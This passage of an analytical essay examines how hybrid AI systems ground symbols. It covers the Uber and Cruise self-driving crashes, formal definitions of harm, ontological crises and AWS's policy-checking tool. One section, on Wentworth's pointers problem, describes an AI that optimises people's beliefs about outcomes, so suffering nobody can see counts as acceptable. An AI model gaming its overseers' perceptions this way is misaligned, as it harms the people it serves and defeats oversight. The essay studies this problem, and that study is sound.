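The delay mattered only because the prediction came so late. Within Uber's braking limits, and ignoring any delay in the system, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 50 metres away when it first labelled the woman a bicycle and about 22 metres away when it registered the emergency. If it had predicted 2.6 seconds before impact that she was crossing, it could have stopped in time without emergency braking.

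### Rules and labels in Tempe

Several of the rules were wrong. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, explains that the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their measured speed that they would cross, but only while it kept labelling them pedestrians, so a brief correct recognition would not have been enough. The rules that discarded the tracking history and delayed braking were also design decisions that a careful reader of the design could have questioned.

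The classifier was wrong too, since it never labelled the woman a pedestrian. The NTSB gives two explanations that are hard to reconcile. In one passage, it attributes the missing label to her crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design did not allow for. In another, it says the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking, and that identifying objects is a challenge for any such system. If the first explanation is right, the software used a person's location to decide whether they were a pedestrian, so an assumption about crosswalks had become part of what "pedestrian" meant. If the second is right, the label failed for some other reason, perhaps because of the bicycle.

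It is also unclear whether the situation was unfamiliar. The street was familiar, because Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Jaywalkers were too, since operators told investigators that they encountered them and Uber trained its operators to expect them. But the NTSB does not describe the examples that Uber used to develop the classifier, and it mentions machine learning only in general terms. The classifier was very probably learned, at least in part. Without its training data, nobody outside Uber can tell whether it made an ordinary error or had learned too narrow a meaning of "pedestrian". The rapid changes of label suggest that the classifier's output was uncertain. If it had learned that "pedestrian" meant "upright figure", it would probably have made the same mistake consistently.

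Much of the car's driving was competent. It stayed in its lane, began to slow for a planned turn and worked out a route around what it took to be a stationary object. But it failed to predict how a person would move, which is a failure of capability. No sensible description of a different goal fits its behaviour towards the woman, so it was not competently pursuing a wrong goal. It held back the brakes because Uber had designed it to, so that part of the failure was a flawed specification.

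The software was only part of the cause. The NTSB names the distracted operator as the probable cause and lists Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. It expects software under development to fail, and mainly criticises Uber for having too few safeguards against the consequences.

### San Francisco: a frontal collision recorded as a side impact

After the San Francisco accident, Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes, and a law firm examined how the company had dealt with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a California regulator, with many details of the software blacked out. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both reports and adds a critique of the car's design.

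On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman crossing against the signal passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the next one. A Nissan driven by a human hit her at about 22 mph and threw her back in front of the robotaxi, which had nobody on board. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her with its left front wheel. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and began to move again a twentieth of a second later.

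According to Exponent, it moved because of how the software had classified the collision:

1. The software first considered what the car had hit. It treated everything other than motor vehicles and large objects as a vulnerable road user, including objects it couldn't identify.
2. It then estimated whether the impact was at the front, rear, left or right, using the position at which it had last tracked the object. Just before the impact, most of the woman was out of view of the lidar sensors. They could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software concluded that she was beside the car and recorded a side impact.
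3. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. For this side impact, the software chose an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to get out of traffic.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it had no need to move. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled in the car's stored map, and the software judged that it had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop.

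The car drove forward about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph, with the woman underneath. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected her legs briefly but neither classified nor tracked them.

Her body resisted the car's motion, so one rear wheel turned out of step with the others. The software treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the impact. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The wheel check helped because it didn't depend on recognising a person, much like a bumper switch that cuts a robot's motors on contact.

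### Before the robotaxi hit her

The software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute and correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Shortly before the Nissan hit her, the software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But the planner checked only whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way, not whether they might hit each other. This was a gap in the rules, since the labels were right and the predictions showed a possible collision.

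After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, she tumbled over its bonnet and roof, and the software recognised her only intermittently. It braked a quarter of a second before impact because it detected something in the road ahead. Koopman describes this as consistent with "forgetting" a pedestrian who had just been hit a few feet away.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided her. Exponent writes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to accept, because by Exponent's own figures the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, and a braking command as late as 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi reached her would have prevented any contact. Koopman uses the same calculation to argue that the car had time to stop. Exponent's conclusion is more convincing for human drivers, because it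 says they typically need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

Koopman also criticises how the robotaxi had driven towards her a few seconds earlier. While she was walking through its lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its model correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. He objects to the rule that let the car speed up towards someone in a crosswalk, which he considers inconsistent with California's requirement of due care.

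### Which parts were at fault?

The car started moving because of a false symbol, "side impact". To choose the right response, it needed to know where the woman was, but it didn't need to recognise her as human, so this failure differs from those of person detectors.

The public record does not show whether a learned component made that mistake. Exponent says a deep-learning model predicted the movements of other road users, but nearly all the detail about perception is blacked out. The collision detector compared several streams of data with a threshold that varied with the circumstances. Engineers could have written it by hand, and if they did, it may have worked as intended but been given a wrong position. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or a software fault that could have contributed to the accident. Koopman therefore places the problem among "functional insufficiencies",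 where a system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation.

The mislabelled map shows that symbols can be wrong without any classifier misreading the scene. The rule depended on whether the car had reached a suitable place to stop, and the software determined this partly from information stored before the trip. Exponent doesn't explain how the wrong label got into the map.

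The rule was also open to criticism. By Exponent's account, the software treated any struck object that was neither large nor a vehicle as a possible person, so it apparently got the more important fact right. But the rule still let the car move once the software had the location wrong. A simpler rule, to stay still after hitting any vulnerable road user, would have made that mistake harmless. It would also have left more robotaxis standing in traffic, and Cruise was already in conflict with the city over cars that held up traffic and emergency crews. Koopman would instead require a remote operator's approval before the car moves again. Exponent observes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact of some kind and investigated before driving on.

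The situation was rare. Cruise explains in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed on the standard US form for safety defects, that the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. The household robot that fails to recognise a resident on the floor has a similar weakness, but its cause is a classifier trained on standing people. In the Cruise accident, the known cause is that the lidar couldn't detect most of the woman's body, and no training would have recovered the missing data. Software that made better use of the left-hand camera might have found her legs.

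Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that this fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By Cruise's count, its cars had driven more than five million miles before the accident without injuring a pedestrian. Even at the higher rate, they had about a 60% chance of driving five million miles without such a collision, so their record was weak evidence that the fault didn't exist.

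### Competence after the impact

The robotaxi comes closer than the Uber car to competently doing the wrong thing. It detected a collision, chose the response its rules prescribed for a side impact and started to pull over. That would have been reasonable if it had brushed against something and nobody had been underneath. Getting out of traffic is also a recognisable goal, and the car's ability to pursue it made the outcome worse, because the car would not have dragged the woman if it had been unable to move after its first stop.

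Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the case also depends on whether engineers could quickly have tuned the system to do the intended task. Within about a month, Cruise reported having an update that would have kept the car still. This supports the view that the system was capable of responding correctly. But if the update added new ways of locating a person under the car, it supplied a missing capability. Cruise doesn't describe the update in enough detail to tell.

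Even on the first view, the accident is not a clear case of goal misgeneralisation, because no public evidence shows that training taught the software a wrong meaning of "side impact". But the accident does show that part of the general argument applies beyond learned classifiers. A planner can follow its rule correctly and still take a harmful action whenever a symbol in that rule is false, whether the error comes from a network, a blocked sensor view or a map.

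The car's competence was also limited. It tried to reach a lane it was already in, and one of its front wheels spun while the woman's body held it back. A system that understood its surroundings well would have flagged both as anomalies.

### The repairs

Uber changed several rules before it resumed testing in December 2018. The software kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, and it could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It no longer delayed braking for a second, and it would brake hard even if this could only reduce the severity of an impact. Uber also raised the limit on how quickly deceleration could change, from 5 to 20 m/s³. It limited its tests to 25 mph, a speed at which it reported no increase in false alarms.

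To check the changes, Uber ran a simulation of the accident with software from September 2018. The NTSB reports that this version labelled the woman a pedestrian from about 88 metres away and predicted that she would cross. It would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash.

This is good evidence that the new system could handle this accident, though it comes from Uber's own test. The test doesn't show how much the new rules contributed, because the new software also labelled the woman correctly. Running the new rules on the old sequence of labels would have separated the two effects. Keeping her tracking history would probably have helped a lot, since her successive positions showed that she was moving sideways, however the software labelled her.

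After the accident, Uber also restored the Volvo's own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians but had switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Uber and Volvo solved both problems so that the systems could run together. Volvo simulated the accident with its own system active and 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, obtained similar results on a closed course, where the standard Volvo either avoided a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

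Volvo's system also has to recognise pedestrians, so it can make its own mistakes. It was useful as a second check because it did not depend on the labels that Uber's software kept changing.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and updated its Collision Detection Subsystem. Despite its name, this subsystem both detects a collision and selects the response, according to Cruise. The update could therefore have changed how the car locates a struck person, what it does afterwards, or both. Cruise did not report the cause of the defect, although the recall form has a field for it. The recall did not cover the planner's failure to anticipate that the Nissan would hit the woman.

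### Finding the cause

Separate components helped the investigators in both cases. The NTSB could compile its timeline because Uber's software recorded labels, predicted paths and planned actions separately. Exponent could trace the dragging back to the side-impact classification and the map. Neither investigation included a car run by a single network for comparison, so the time saved by the separate components is unknown.

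As with the household robot's log, the recorded symbols were not enough by themselves to show which labels were wrong. Investigators knew that "side impact" was wrong from video, physical evidence and the woman's injuries. Even when they knew a label was wrong, they could not always explain why. Exponent attributed the false side impact to the raised leg and the obstructed view. The NTSB established that the Uber car had labelled a pedestrian a bicycle, but could not establish what led the classifier to do so.

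Neither investigation traced its accident to a single component. Exponent states that it could not assign a single root cause to the San Francisco accident, because the car, the Nissan, the pedestrian and their surroundings interacted in complex ways. In Tempe, the unstable label did harm partly because another part of the software discarded the tracking history whenever the label changed. An engineer who tested the classifier alone might have considered a brief change from "vehicle" to "bicycle" unimportant.

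People and procedures also slowed the discovery. Koopman concludes that Cruise's remote assistance contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately. According to the investigation Cruise filed, an engineer sent the first message informing staff across the company at 3:45 the next morning, about six hours after the accident. The full video had been available since 2:14, but the system did not notify anyone until 6:28.

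### Other recall filings

Three other Cruise recalls concern misjudgements by the software, though the filings give less detail. In 2022, Cruise reported that one of its cars had stopped because of a speeding vehicle, which the car expected to turn right from a right-turn lane. The company defended this prediction as reasonable and said it had filed the recall in deference to the regulator. The Uber car had also used lanes to predict movement, expecting a "bicycle" in the left lane to continue along it. Such assumptions usually hold, but they fail when a road user does something unusual, which is often when a correct prediction matters most.

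In 2023, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* described software that could inaccurately predict the movements of articulated vehicles, which bend in the middle. The company had installed an update on all affected cars by 25 March. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* for a 2024 recall over unexpected braking mentions reduced sensor precision when other road users followed closely, and mistaken responses to a perceived risk ahead. Neither form reports the cause, so readers can't tell whether the mistaken prediction or perceived risk came from a handwritten rule or a learned model.

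In 2023 the US vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into the broader question of whether Cruise's cars showed appropriate caution around pedestrians in the road, after two reports of crashes involving pedestrians. It had also found two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. An update that keeps a car still after it hits someone would not address that question, which is about how the cars drive before any collision.

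## Grounding the predicate "harm"

Investigators of the San Francisco accident could establish from the evidence that the label "side impact" was false, but even a complete record of an event may not be enough to establish whether the symbol "harm" was applied correctly.

Suppose the household robot has the rule "never harm a resident", and its arm knocks a resident's hand away from the stove, leaving a bruise. The robot spared her a burn if the hotplate was on, but hurt her for nothing if it was off. The camera images can be identical in both cases, because the difference lies in what would have happened if the robot hadn't acted. Whether the robot harmed her also depends on her interests, since a bruise matters more to someone whose blood doesn't clot. Even people who agree on every fact can disagree about what counts as harm. If the robot drives carefully around a resident lying on the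 floor and doesn't call for help, some will say it harmed her and others that it only failed to help.

Annotators mostly agree about what counts as "human", but there may be no agreed labels from which to learn "harm". The philosopher Ben Bradley called the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-defined ones. Two groups of researchers have instead tried to define harm exactly.

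### Two definitions

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened to a person with what would have happened under some default action, such as giving no treatment. They assume a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes and from hidden background factors that differ between people. If an agent took action a in context x and the outcome was y, the harm is

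h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

where ā is the default action, U is the person's utility (a number for how good a result is for them), and the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default might have produced. The probability takes account of what happened, since a patient's death is evidence about their hidden traits. The maximum means that only outcomes in which the person would have been better off count. To estimate harm before acting, one averages h over the possible outcomes.

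Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility d instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- **H1.** The person's utility in the actual outcome is below d.
- **H2.** For some alternative action, taking the actual one instead caused this outcome instead of a better one.

The harm is strict if a third condition also holds:

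- **H3.** The alternative action would not in fact have led to something even worse.

"Caused" has a technical meaning here, from a definition by Beckers and colleagues that lets one hold some facts fixed as they actually were. They take Bradley's example of Batman, who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so simply comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise shows no harm. Their definition lets one hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. Batman would then have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him.

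The third condition matters in their example of a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead on a motorway. The self-driving car steers into the safety fence, slightly injuring its passenger, Bob, who would have been badly injured if it had done nothing. If the model includes only those two options and the default is no injury, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob thinks he could have steered around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If the model includes "alert Bob" as a third option, and he is right, the car strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues show that the dispute is about which options belong in the model, but they don't try to settle it.

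### One disease and two treatments

Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Either way, 80% of patients survive.

In their causal model, three independent hidden traits decide each patient's fate. Half of patients are robust and would survive untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Survival counts as 1 and death as 0. With "no treatment" as the default, the expected harm is the probability that a patient dies but would have lived untreated:

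- Treatment 1 fails only in patients who are resistant and not robust. They would have died anyway, so the harm is 0.
- Treatment 2 kills allergic patients, half of whom are robust. The harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

This matches the preference that Richens and colleagues attribute to doctors, who favour treatment 1.

Under the account of Beckers and colleagues, suppose the default utility is that of survival, so every death meets H1. If "no treatment" is the only alternative in the model, the results are the same. But the definition allows any available alternative, so the two treatments can be compared with each other. With treatment 1, 16% of patients (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8) die who would have lived with treatment 2. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and 80% of them would have lived with treatment 1, which is also 16% of all patients. The two treatments are equally harmful on this comparison.

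| Definition and assumptions | Harmed by treatment 1 | Harmed by treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues, default "no treatment" | 0% | 10% |
| Richens and colleagues, default "treatment 1" | 0% | 16% |
| Richens and colleagues, default "treatment 2" | 16% | 0% |
| Beckers and colleagues, only alternative "no treatment" | 0% | 10% |
| Beckers and colleagues, all three options | 16% | 16% |
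| Beckers and colleagues, default utility that of death | 0% | 0% |

Each group uses cases like these against the other. Richens and colleagues object to a quantitative version of the rival account because it implies that treatment 1 causes harm, even though treatment 1 leaves nobody worse off than no treatment would. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the normal medicine to a patient, who then has a very rare and severe reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the doctor took the default, so counterfactual harm is zero by definition. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a baseline for comparison and that the natural baseline here is no treatment.

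That reply is fair, but it requires someone to recognise the natural baseline in each case, which a planner applying the formula cannot do itself.

### Getting an input wrong

Both definitions need a causal model, a default and utilities, and an error in any of them can reverse the verdict.

The causal model is the hardest to learn, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. A perfect trial of treatment 2 would show that 50% of patients survive without it and 80% with it. Given those figures, the treatment could harm anywhere from no patients, if none of the allergic ones are robust, to 20% of patients, if all of them are. Enrolling more patients would not narrow this range. This is the same kind of non-identifiability as in the driving model that confused pedestrians with red lights.

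Richens and colleagues suggest planning with an upper bound on harm when the causal model is unknown. For outcomes of this kind, the harm is at most the probability of surviving under the default or the probability of dying under the treatment, whichever is smaller. The bound keeps an agent cautious, but here it is 20% for both treatments, so it doesn't distinguish between them as the definition was meant to. An added assumption would restore the distinction. For example, a doctor might know from the drug's chemistry that treatment 1 never kills anyone.

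The default can be a matter of convention. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a diner who doesn't tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and the default is to receive one, but not in much of Europe. In another of their examples, software that reads brain scans more accurately than people do misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what a human reader would probably have found. The hospital argues that using the software was the best policy, so the death can fairly be compared only with other possible outcomes of that policy. The two sides may agree on the medical facts and still use different defaults.

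The choice of utilities can also change which treatment counts as more harmful. Suppose treatment 1 leaves every survivor with a lasting disability, and patients value survival with that disability at 0.7 instead of 1. The robust half would have recovered fully without treatment, so each of them loses 0.3. The expected harm is then 0.15, which makes treatment 1 more harmful than treatment 2. A system that recorded only survival would still classify treatment 1 as harmless and recommend it.

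Even the right model and utilities may not determine whether an act is harmful. Richens and colleagues describe a thief who steals one dollar from Bob and so prevents a second thief from stealing two, and a marksman who painlessly kills a captive as the only way to spare him death by torture. The equations are the same in both cases, yet many people would say that the thief harmed Bob and that the marksman did not harm the captive. To get both answers, Richens and colleagues count only the direct effect of the theft but the total effect of the shot, which they defend as asking two different questions about harm. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who is free to choose causal paths can tailor the result, and in these two cases the choice does seem to follow the intuition it was supposed to explain.

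The definitions are more useful when the default is obvious. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies them to software that helps an expert with classification. The default is the expert working alone, and the software does harm when the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with its help. The method looks for settings that keep the average harm below a limit the user chooses. Richens and colleagues applied their definition to a published model of how patients respond to the drug aripiprazole. In the model, a dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. This result depends on the model being right about how each individual would have responded to a different dose, which trial averages cannot confirm.

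### Learning harm from examples

An engineer might skip the definitions, have people label thousands of recorded incidents "harm" or "no harm", and train a classifier on them. Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if, like this classifier, it scores only the context, the action and the outcome. They prove that for any factual objective, there is some change in how outcomes arise after which maximising the objective can lead to needless harm. The agent may then choose an action even though another is at least as good for the person on average and causes less expected harm. The theorem requires at least two actions besides the default, and a person who cares to some degree about outcomes.

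Two imaginary hospitals, where a pair of treatments have identical survival rates, illustrate the idea behind the proof. In the first, the patients who die under treatment A would have lived untreated, while in the second they would have died anyway. The recorded facts are the same, so a factual objective ranks the treatments in the same order in both hospitals. But the right order differs, so the objective must be wrong in one of them, and retraining there doesn't help.

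This argument holds even if the classifier made no mistakes in training and people labelled every incident correctly. But the theorem shows only that a damaging change exists, not how likely the agent is to meet one. Richens and colleagues propose maximising U − λh instead, where λ sets how strongly the agent avoids harm. They prove that this objective stays safe after any such change, assuming the agent has the true causal model of the new environment. They acknowledge that in complex settings it would have only an approximation. Their solution therefore moves the learning problem from "harm" to the causal model, where errors are at least easier to state.

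Disagreement between labellers adds a problem that more data can't solve. A person detector that misses residents on the floor improves when engineers add pictures of people lying down, because everyone agrees on the labels. Suppose instead that American annotators label videos of restaurants, and the classifier learns that leaving without tipping is harm. It would apply the same label in a French restaurant, and French annotators would call that an error. The engineers could add French videos, but they would have to decide whose label applies to an American tourist in Paris. A majority vote would give each video a single label without resolving whose label should apply.

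The euthanasia of a patient in great pain is a more serious example for a robot that must never harm anyone. Beckers and colleagues treat people's disagreement about it as a disagreement about the right default, and they consider it a strength that their definition can represent both views. That is useful to a court, which can hear arguments for each default, but a planner has to act on one of them.

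### Goals defined in someone else's model

Two older statements of the difficulty concern goals in general. The first is de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent predicts the results of its actions with a model of the world, which de Blanc calls its ontology, and its goal may refer to things in that model. If the agent replaces the model with a better one, the old goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, which the agent must resolve before it can plan.

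Suppose a medical robot's model gives each patient one of two states, alive (utility 1) or dead (utility 0). Engineers then install a better model that tracks heart, lung and brain activity separately. The new model can precisely describe a patient on a ventilator with no brain activity, but the old utility function assigns no number to that state. Somebody has to decide how the new states correspond to the old ones, because the old goal doesn't specify this.

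The household robot that mistakes "upright figure" for "human" has a symbol with a definite but wrong meaning, whereas after an ontological crisis the symbol may have no settled meaning at all. De Blanc argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for resolving such crises, and he tries several approaches on concrete examples. A hybrid system has the advantage that its rules list the concepts they depend on, so engineers who replace the perception module can at least see which symbols need a new definition.

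In his post *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth imagines an AI that is supposed to serve his values and that shows him pictures of possible worlds to rank. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. The pictures don't show it, so he ranks that world about as high as an otherwise similar one without the genocide, although he would much prefer the second.

Wentworth's explanation is that people care about latent variables, which are parts of their understanding of the world that they don't observe directly, such as whether a stranger is suffering. They want the stranger not to suffer, which is different from wanting to believe that the stranger isn't suffering. But a machine trained on their rankings learns from their beliefs. *The pointers problem distilled* explains that the machine would then optimise people's estimates of their values, and suffering that nobody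 can see would count as acceptable.

The same could happen with labels for "harm". If care-home staff label video clips of the robot at work, they will mark a clip as harmless if a resident's bruise appears only the next day. A classifier that reproduced their labels perfectly would have learned "harm that staff notice on video". Hospital records could correct some of these labels, but a resident's fear of the robot might not appear in any record.

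Readers of the post disagreed about which problem it had identified. The first candidate is that a person's latent variable may correspond to nothing in the machine's model, or to nothing in the world. The second is that the machine may already have a suitable concept, but it is difficult to build a training signal that picks it out. Some critics thought these problems were too different to share a name. Others answered that the first is part of the second, since a matching concept makes it possible to point to what people value, but a training signal must still pick out that concept. A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, separates several such problems and notes that the framing assumes an interest in something like value learning, in which machines acquire human values.

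A designer who writes "never harm a resident" by hand avoids value learning for the rule itself, but the classifier for "harm" still has to learn what people care about. Unlike de Blanc's agent, whose goal is well defined in its own model at first and loses that definition later, the designer's robot starts with a word that is defined, as far as it is defined at all, in the models of the people around it.

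### A commercial system that turns text into logic

Companies already sell hybrid systems that ground abstract terms, though these work on text rather than camera images. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers Automated Reasoning checks, which test a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the customer's rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a technical paper by An, Bayless and colleagues first posted in November 2025, explains how the system works.

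A language model first translates the policy document into logical rules and a list of variables, each described in plain English. Experts can then correct the result. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion, and a solver (a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true together) checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the rules.

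An and colleagues illustrate this with a park's price list. A senior with $35.40 wants to visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers that this isn't enough. At first sight that is right:

1. Low-season admission is 75% of $50, or $37.50.
2. The 40% senior discount reduces this to $22.50, and a processing fee raises it to $32.50.
3. With 10% tax, the price is $35.75.

But visitors can also pay partly with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value. Using credits limits the discount to 25%, so the price before tax rises to $38.125. The senior can cover $15 of this with credits that cost $9 and pay the rest in cash. The total with tax is $35.34, which is within the budget. The solver found this case and reported that the chatbot's answer might be true or false. Two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, had judged the answer valid.

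The solver's reasoning is reliable, so most of the risk is in the translation, which has the same role as the grounding classifier f. AWS lets users check the translation by reading the rules in structured English and by writing test questions with the results they expect. The system can also generate test cases from the rules. The solver derives the results of these cases correctly from the rules, so if an expert disagrees with a result, the error must be in the rules.

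To detect ambiguity in an answer, the system has three language models translate it separately. The confidence in a claim is the share of translations that imply the claim without contradicting its premises. By default, all three must agree. Otherwise the system reports "TranslationAmbiguous" and shows the user two conflicting translations, along with a situation where one is true and the other false. This handles doubt better than most person detectors can, because it shows the user exactly what is unclear.

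An and colleagues tested the system on 1,689 items from ConditionalQA-logic, a dataset it had not been trained on. The answer followed from the policy in 1,131 items and did not in the other 558. The table compares three versions of the system with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from 2025, which judged the answers directly.

| Method | Wrongly approved, of 558 | Rightly approved, of 1,131 | Share of approvals that were right | Soundness |
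|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations, all must agree | 10 | 169 | 94.4% | 99.4% |
| Three translations, two must agree | 14 | 191 | 93.2% | 99.2% |
| One translation | 27 | 317 | 92.2% | 98.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 35 | 400 | 92.0% | 97.9% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 49 | 622 | 92.7% | 97.1% |

The paper's main claim is that soundness exceeds 99%. It defines soundness as the share of all decisions, including rejections, that were not wrong approvals, so a checker that rejected everything would score 100%. About one in 18 of the system's approvals was wrong, compared with one in 14 for Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking. The system approved only 15% of the correct answers, and its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42%. AWS advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy" when it launched the service, a figure customers could easily misread.

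The system is cautious because An and colleagues wanted to avoid false approvals in fields such as finance and health care. It let through 10 bad answers, compared with 49 for the language model with extended thinking. A company that can send every rejected answer to a person may find this trade-off worthwhile.

The results are also evidence about how consistently language models ground symbols. Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals, but also almost half of the right ones. The models evidently often translated the same text differently, even though the variables had written descriptions and concerned matters such as fees and eligibility. They would probably agree less often about "harm", which the test did not include. In the 10 wrong approvals that remained, all three translations agreed.

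Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett check translations differently in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. They translate a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again, then test whether the two logical versions are equivalent. They evaluated the method on two Texas legal codes, covering transport and wildlife. A mismatch helps to locate the faulty step. A match is weaker evidence, because a model that always took "harm" to mean physical injury could make the same mistake in both versions.

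Because a sentence can have several admissible readings, *FOL-Proof* (2026) certifies a translation if it is logically equivalent to at least one reading that the system's linguistic analysis derives. This is a sensible test of whether the translation is faithful to the sentence. But "do not harm the patient" could mean not making her worse off than she was before, than she would be without treatment, or than she would be under the best available treatment. If all three readings are admissible, a hospital couldn't tell from the certification whether the system had used the one the hospital meant.

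AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls variable descriptions "the single most important factor in translation accuracy" and warns that vague ones lead to ambiguous results or the wrong variables. It also tells customers to avoid policies that require the translation step to compute or interpret a value. A variable described as "true if the advice harms the patient" would require the translation step to interpret whether the advice is harmful.

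The practical alternative is to replace "harm" with concrete conditions, as Ye and colleagues did when they had experts write the safety rules for a robot arm. A clinic could forbid its chatbot from recommending more than a fixed daily dose of a painkiller, or from recommending the drug at all to anyone who reports an allergy to it. Language models can translate such conditions fairly reliably, and doctors can debate them in advance. But a dose below the limit may still hurt a patient whose kidneys clear the drug slowly. If nobody wrote a rule about kidneys, the solver would correctly classify the advice as compliant with the policy.
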